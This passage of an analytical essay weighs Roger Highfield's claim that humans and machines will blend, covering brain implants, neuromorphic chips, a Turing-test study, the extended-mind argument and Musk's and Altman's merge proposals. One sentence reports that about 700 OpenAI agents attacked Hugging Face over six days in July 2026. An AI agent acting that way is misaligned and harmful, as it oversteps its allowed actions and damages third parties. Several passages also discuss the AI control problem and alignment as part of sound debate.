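The benefit of such implants to most users' daily lives is less certain than the best cases suggest. Only 17.9% of the 112 studies in the 2025 review assessed clinical outcomes. Most measured how accurately the software decoded signals or how well people performed set tasks.

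### Machines that resemble brains

Highfield expected AI to become more like human intelligence thanks to efforts like the Human Brain Project. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind it, had said in 2009 that a working simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. Many neuroscientists thought this premature, and in 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter attacking the project's aims and management. New leaders then shifted its focus to shared research tools.

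By its end, the project had produced detailed maps of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers share data and run simulations. It had also supported computer models of individual patients' brains, which French doctors were testing to guide epilepsy surgery. It had not simulated a whole human brain. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) still treats a copy of one person's brain that could learn and respond like the original as a future possibility, "if technology can catch up".

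Neuromorphic computing has advanced further. In a conventional computer, data travel constantly between memory and processor, which uses a lot of energy. A neuromorphic chip keeps the two together and, like a brain, sends brief pulses only when it has something to signal. The Human Brain Project helped pay for two such machines, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion artificial neurons spread over 1,152 chips. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each far more complicated than Intel's. So far engineers have used these chips mainly for research and for specialised jobs where saving power is important.

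The leading AI systems were developed differently, though their artificial neurons descend from a very simplified mathematical model of a nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The great improvements since 2012 have come mainly from larger networks, more data and more computing power. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. They were trying to improve machine translation, not copying a circuit in the brain. Developers train such a network to predict the next word in vast quantities of text, adjusting its internal settings after each error, and then train it further on tasks and on people's judgements of its answers.

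Highfield was right that AI could become more like us, but largely wrong about why. AI learned from what people had written, without anyone first having to find out how their brains produced it.

Progress on his last example, cultured brain cells, has been slow and rather odd. In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida connected about 25,000 rat neurons to a flight simulator, and a few years later Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading used rat neurons to steer a small wheeled robot. The best-known successor is DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs described in the journal Neuron in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and had them play Pong.

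Electrical signals told the cells where the ball was, and their firing moved the paddle. They received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Within five minutes the rallies were getting longer. Kagan's team interpreted this as learning, but other neuroscientists objected to the word "sentience" in the paper's title. The company began selling a boxed version in 2025, mainly for laboratory research. Longer rallies in Pong are an advance on keeping a simulated aeroplane level, but cultured neurons have contributed nothing to the AI systems that most people use.

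### Telling people and machines apart

Highfield predicted that "within a few decades" it would be harder to distinguish humans from thinking machines. In conversation, this took ten years. The clearest evidence is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. They closely followed Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to say which was which. Each judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with an AI system, and had to pick the human after five minutes.

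Jones and Bergen recruited 284 people, a mix of students and paid online participants. Judges who can't tell machine from human should choose the machine half the time. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the actual humans. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56%, which was indistinguishable from chance. ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot included as a check, scored 23%.

The two successful systems had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 scored only 36%. Five minutes is also short, and a judge who knew the weaknesses of these systems might have done better. Even so, a machine passed the test that Turing had described.

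This result only partly supports Highfield's prediction, because he expected the distinction between people and machines to blur as bodies and devices merged. No participant needed an implant, and the machines had no living parts. They resembled people only in typed words, and anyone who had walked into the room would have known at once which was the person. People who now have brain implants are no harder to tell from machines than anyone else.

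### Highfield's later work

Highfield also hoped the Virtual Physiological Human would make AI more like us, but it led him to computer models meant to predict what a body will do, not to think. Peter Coveney, a computational scientist at University College London and Highfield's co-author since the 1990s, was among the researchers involved. In 2023 the two published *Virtual You*, a book about "digital twins", which are computer models of individual patients, built from their own data. Doctors might one day try out a treatment on a patient's digital twin before giving it. Coveney and Highfield want to combine machine learning with models based on physics and biology.

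Highfield (2026) draws a sharper contrast with AI in *How Science Works*, an article from that October. He begins with AI's "confident nonsense" and asks whether neural networks' predictions could come with estimates of uncertainty, as weather forecasts do. He compares these networks with "mechanistic" models, which people build from an understanding of how something works. His example is CovidSim, the epidemic simulation that influenced Britain's first lockdown. Coveney's team counted 940 inputs in it, studied 60 and found that 19 dominated the predictions. Three of those 19, including the effectiveness of social distancing, explained between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths.

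Researchers could ask what each of those inputs meant, but the individual weights in a neural network have no such meaning. These weights are the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and there may be billions of them. Coveney and Wouter Edeling have devised a way to estimate how uncertainty in the weights affects some of a network's predictions without first working out which weights matter most. Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's false statements.

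Highfield's emphasis has changed a good deal since 2015. He now treats AI and mechanistic models as two different ways of making predictions, and he complains that AI gives no measure of how wrong its predictions might be. *How to Reinvent Invention* (Highfield, November 2026) mentioned AI only in passing, saying that American competitors of a Cambridge engineering laboratory were applying it to design. AI in this role is much closer to the tools in his museum than to the rainbow of intelligences. He does not appear to have returned in print to the prediction that people and thinking machines will become hard to tell apart.

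## Does blending humans and machines answer the worry about AI?

Blending humans and machines mostly does not answer the worry, because a dangerous AI could exist alongside any number of blended people. People and machines may well blend, and that would make the "us and them" picture too simple. Highfield asserts that the blending will happen and argues, from the history of tools, that it makes that picture wrong. He never says that it would make AI safer. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have come much closer to saying so, and a reader who finds the essay reassuring has probably read that claim into it.

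### Otto's notebook

Highfield could have used a better argument than his list of medical devices. The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that some thinking takes place partly outside the skull. Andy Clark also answered Brockman's question in 2015.

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but only about a third of a second on the screen, including the time needed to select the button. Players often rotate a shape on the screen just to find out whether it fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, so the only objection to counting its work too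 is that it happens outside the head, and whether that matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that if we would call a process thinking inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens elsewhere.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was there even before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and also goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They add a twin who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the address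 as 51st Street. The twin goes to 51st Street, so the two men seem to have different beliefs even though they differ only in what is written in their notebooks.

A notebook counts as part of the mind only if its owner relies on it as Otto does. He rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They answer the objection that Otto can't read his notebook in the dark or take it into the shower by pointing out that Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep.

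The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that marks on paper mean something only because people read them in a certain way, whereas thoughts have meaning without a reader. This is a serious objection to calling the notebook's contents beliefs. It is weaker against the more modest view that Otto and his notebook work as a single system, which is all Highfield needs. The modest view even improves on his case, because it makes surgery irrelevant, so Gleiser's phone becomes a better example of blending than Highfield's pacemakers.

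A chatbot fits the example less well, because it composes answers that its user has never seen or accepted, and a careful user checks them. Someone who stops checking is closer to relying on it the way Otto relies on his notebook, but is also easier to mislead. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had slipped into his notebook, but leave the question open. That is the case to worry about with AI, because the more completely people rely on a system, the more it can harm them if its goals are wrong.

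### What a continuum leaves in place

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Highfield's conclusion that smarter machines do "not mean a world of us or them" doesn't follow. A continuum between humans and machines still has wholly artificial machines at one end. Those are the machines that worried Russell and Yudkowsky, and they would be just as dangerous if half the population had implants.

The worry about AI requires only a powerful system with the wrong goals, not a sharp divide between humans and machines. Humans have fought one another throughout history even though they are the same kind of being. Highfield could therefore be right about "us and them" without reducing the danger.

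His appeal to history has a different weakness. Flints, difference engines and Otto's notebook have no goals and do nothing until somebody uses them. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by choosing their own next steps, can act while nobody is watching and in ways nobody requested. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over six days in July 2026.

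A defender of Highfield could answer that people have long made good use of horses, dogs and employees, who all have goals of their own. These are better precedents than flints. But people control horses, as they control Tegmark's tigers, by being smarter, and employees have much the same needs as their employers and live under the same laws. Neither safeguard would apply to a machine that could outthink its owner.

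Timing is also a problem for his argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of the best-known enthusiasts for merging, predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Fortune (2026). Even on his forecast, then, machines would match humans about sixteen years before the two merged. Brain-computer implants need surgery and years of trials, and very few people have one so far. By contrast, Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day.

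AI might close the gap by speeding up work on implants. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that AI will accelerate the necessary neuroscience and engineering. That is plausible, but if the implants depend on very capable AI, they will arrive after the danger they are meant to address.

### Merging as protection against AI

Musk has made the boldest claims for merging. He launched Neuralink in 2016, and Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes its mission as "getting ahead of superhuman intelligence". In 2017, as Teslarati reported, he said that a fast connection to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem". The control problem is how people could stay in charge of a system smarter than they are. The usefulness problem, as he meant it, is whether people would still have anything to contribute to the economy. He based his argument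 on speed, estimating that a person types at about 10 bits per second while a computer communicates at a trillion.

When Musk presented Neuralink's technology in 2019, he said that even harmless AI would leave people behind, but that with an implant "we can actually go along for the ride", as Verdict quotes him. This is a much weaker promise, because a passenger does not control the vehicle. He also told Axios, in *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence" so that nobody could monopolise it.

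Musk returned to the theme in April 2026, while testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". Neuralink's website makes the more modest promise of restoring autonomy to people with unmet medical needs, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) points out. Musk also founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI, so he stands to profit both from advanced AI and from the implant that is supposed to protect people from it.

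In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that two species that both want to dominate the planet are bound to clash, so "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans might serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.) He used "merge" loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media.

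Altman has a stake in the idea too, as a co-founder of Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* reported a valuation of $850 million before the company had fully launched. OpenAI joined Merge Labs' first funding round in January 2026, and says he is involved "in a personal capacity". These interests are a reason to look for the argument behind the slogan, though they don't make either man wrong.

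The best argument for blending is that people don't usually want to destroy part of themselves. If an AI were part of a person, its success would be that person's success, not a rival's. However, this assumes that the artificial part takes its goals from the human part. Connecting the two lets them exchange signals but doesn't determine the goals of either. A tumour, for example, is part of a patient and can still kill them. People would have to solve value alignment for an AI that was part of a person, just as they would for a separate one.

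Altman seems to have accepted this by 2025. He still expected a slow merge, in which some people would choose to "plug in", but he suggested first solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, and did not include merging as a step. His earlier hope for "one team" whose members all care about each other also describes the result of alignment, and belonging to a single species has never been enough to make everyone care about each other.

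Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* defends merging with machines by arguing that the alternatives are worse. It argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and that without some "accelerated fusion of man and machine" people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world. This is a reason to want more capable people, but it doesn't show that they could control the machines or that people who merged would look after everyone else.

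### Could an implant keep up?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brain implants were unlikely to make anyone vastly more intelligent. He began with the medical risks, including infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep-brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. A severely disabled person might reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy one would want a very large benefit in return.

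Bostrom doubted that connecting brains to computers would bring much benefit. People can already use computers through their eyes and hands, and the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. A faster connection wouldn't help the brain make sense of that data. Nor could people download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way, as *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains. To speed up thought itself, engineers would have to replace or upgrade nearly all of the brain. They would then have built a human-level AI, and Bostrom saw no reason to put it inside a skull.

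The best answer is that he measured how quickly information enters the brain, whereas Musk complained about how slowly it leaves, through speech and typing. A person who could convey intentions faster and more exactly might direct an AI better without becoming any cleverer. People and machines can also do better together than either can alone. In the years after Kasparov's defeat, a competent player with a chess program could beat both the best humans and more powerful computers.

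Both replies are now somewhat weaker. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that people think and act at roughly 10 bits per second whatever the task, which is the figure Musk gave for typing. If they are right, most of the delay is in the brain, not the fingers. Chess programs have also become so strong that a human partner now adds very little. Requiring a person to approve every decision may still make an AI safer, but it will also make the AI slower than a rival that doesn't need approval. Bostrom's case against implants as a way of keeping pace with superintelligence therefore looks strong, though implants still have plenty of other uses.

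### Would the person survive?

Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind, asks whether a person would survive merging with AI. She does not object to chips that supplement the brain, but she believes that chips that replace enough healthy tissue may end the person's life. TNW (2019) quotes her warning that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

Schneider argues against the transhumanist idea that a person is a pattern of information. In an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*, published as *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she tests it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, and the android has all his memories, but Jake climbs out of the scanner in his old body, still ill. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both would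 be Jake, but they are plainly two people. Schneider considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. That would make the man in the scanner the real Jake, but it would also mean that nobody survives by uploading.

Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a slower product called "Merge", which moves a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. The customer dies if people are essentially their brains, but may survive if people are their memories and character, provided the enhancements don't change those too much. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, so Turner and Schneider recommend humility and, for now, avoiding devices that replace brain tissue.

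The strongest reply is that the change could be gradual. Bodies replace their molecules all the time, and Kurzweil compares himself to the pattern water makes rushing past rocks in a stream. If surgeons could replace Jake's brain a few cells at a time, there would be no second Jake and no break in his path. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and argued that what matters in survival is the continuation of memories, intentions and character, not strict identity. Schneider can still answer that an artificial replacement might not be conscious. The person could then disappear while something with the same memories went on talking, and nobody knows how to rule that out.

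The objection hardly applies to present implants, which leave the brain in place. *Embrace the Fusion with Neural Technology*, an essay about medical devices on an Emory University blog, notes that users describe the devices as restoring or preserving their identity. Otto doesn't cease to exist when he buys a notebook, either. But these implants also leave the brain thinking at its usual speed, the limit Bostrom identified. The artificial part would have to do most of the thinking to keep pace with a superintelligence, which would make it much harder to say that the merger had protected the person who agreed to it.
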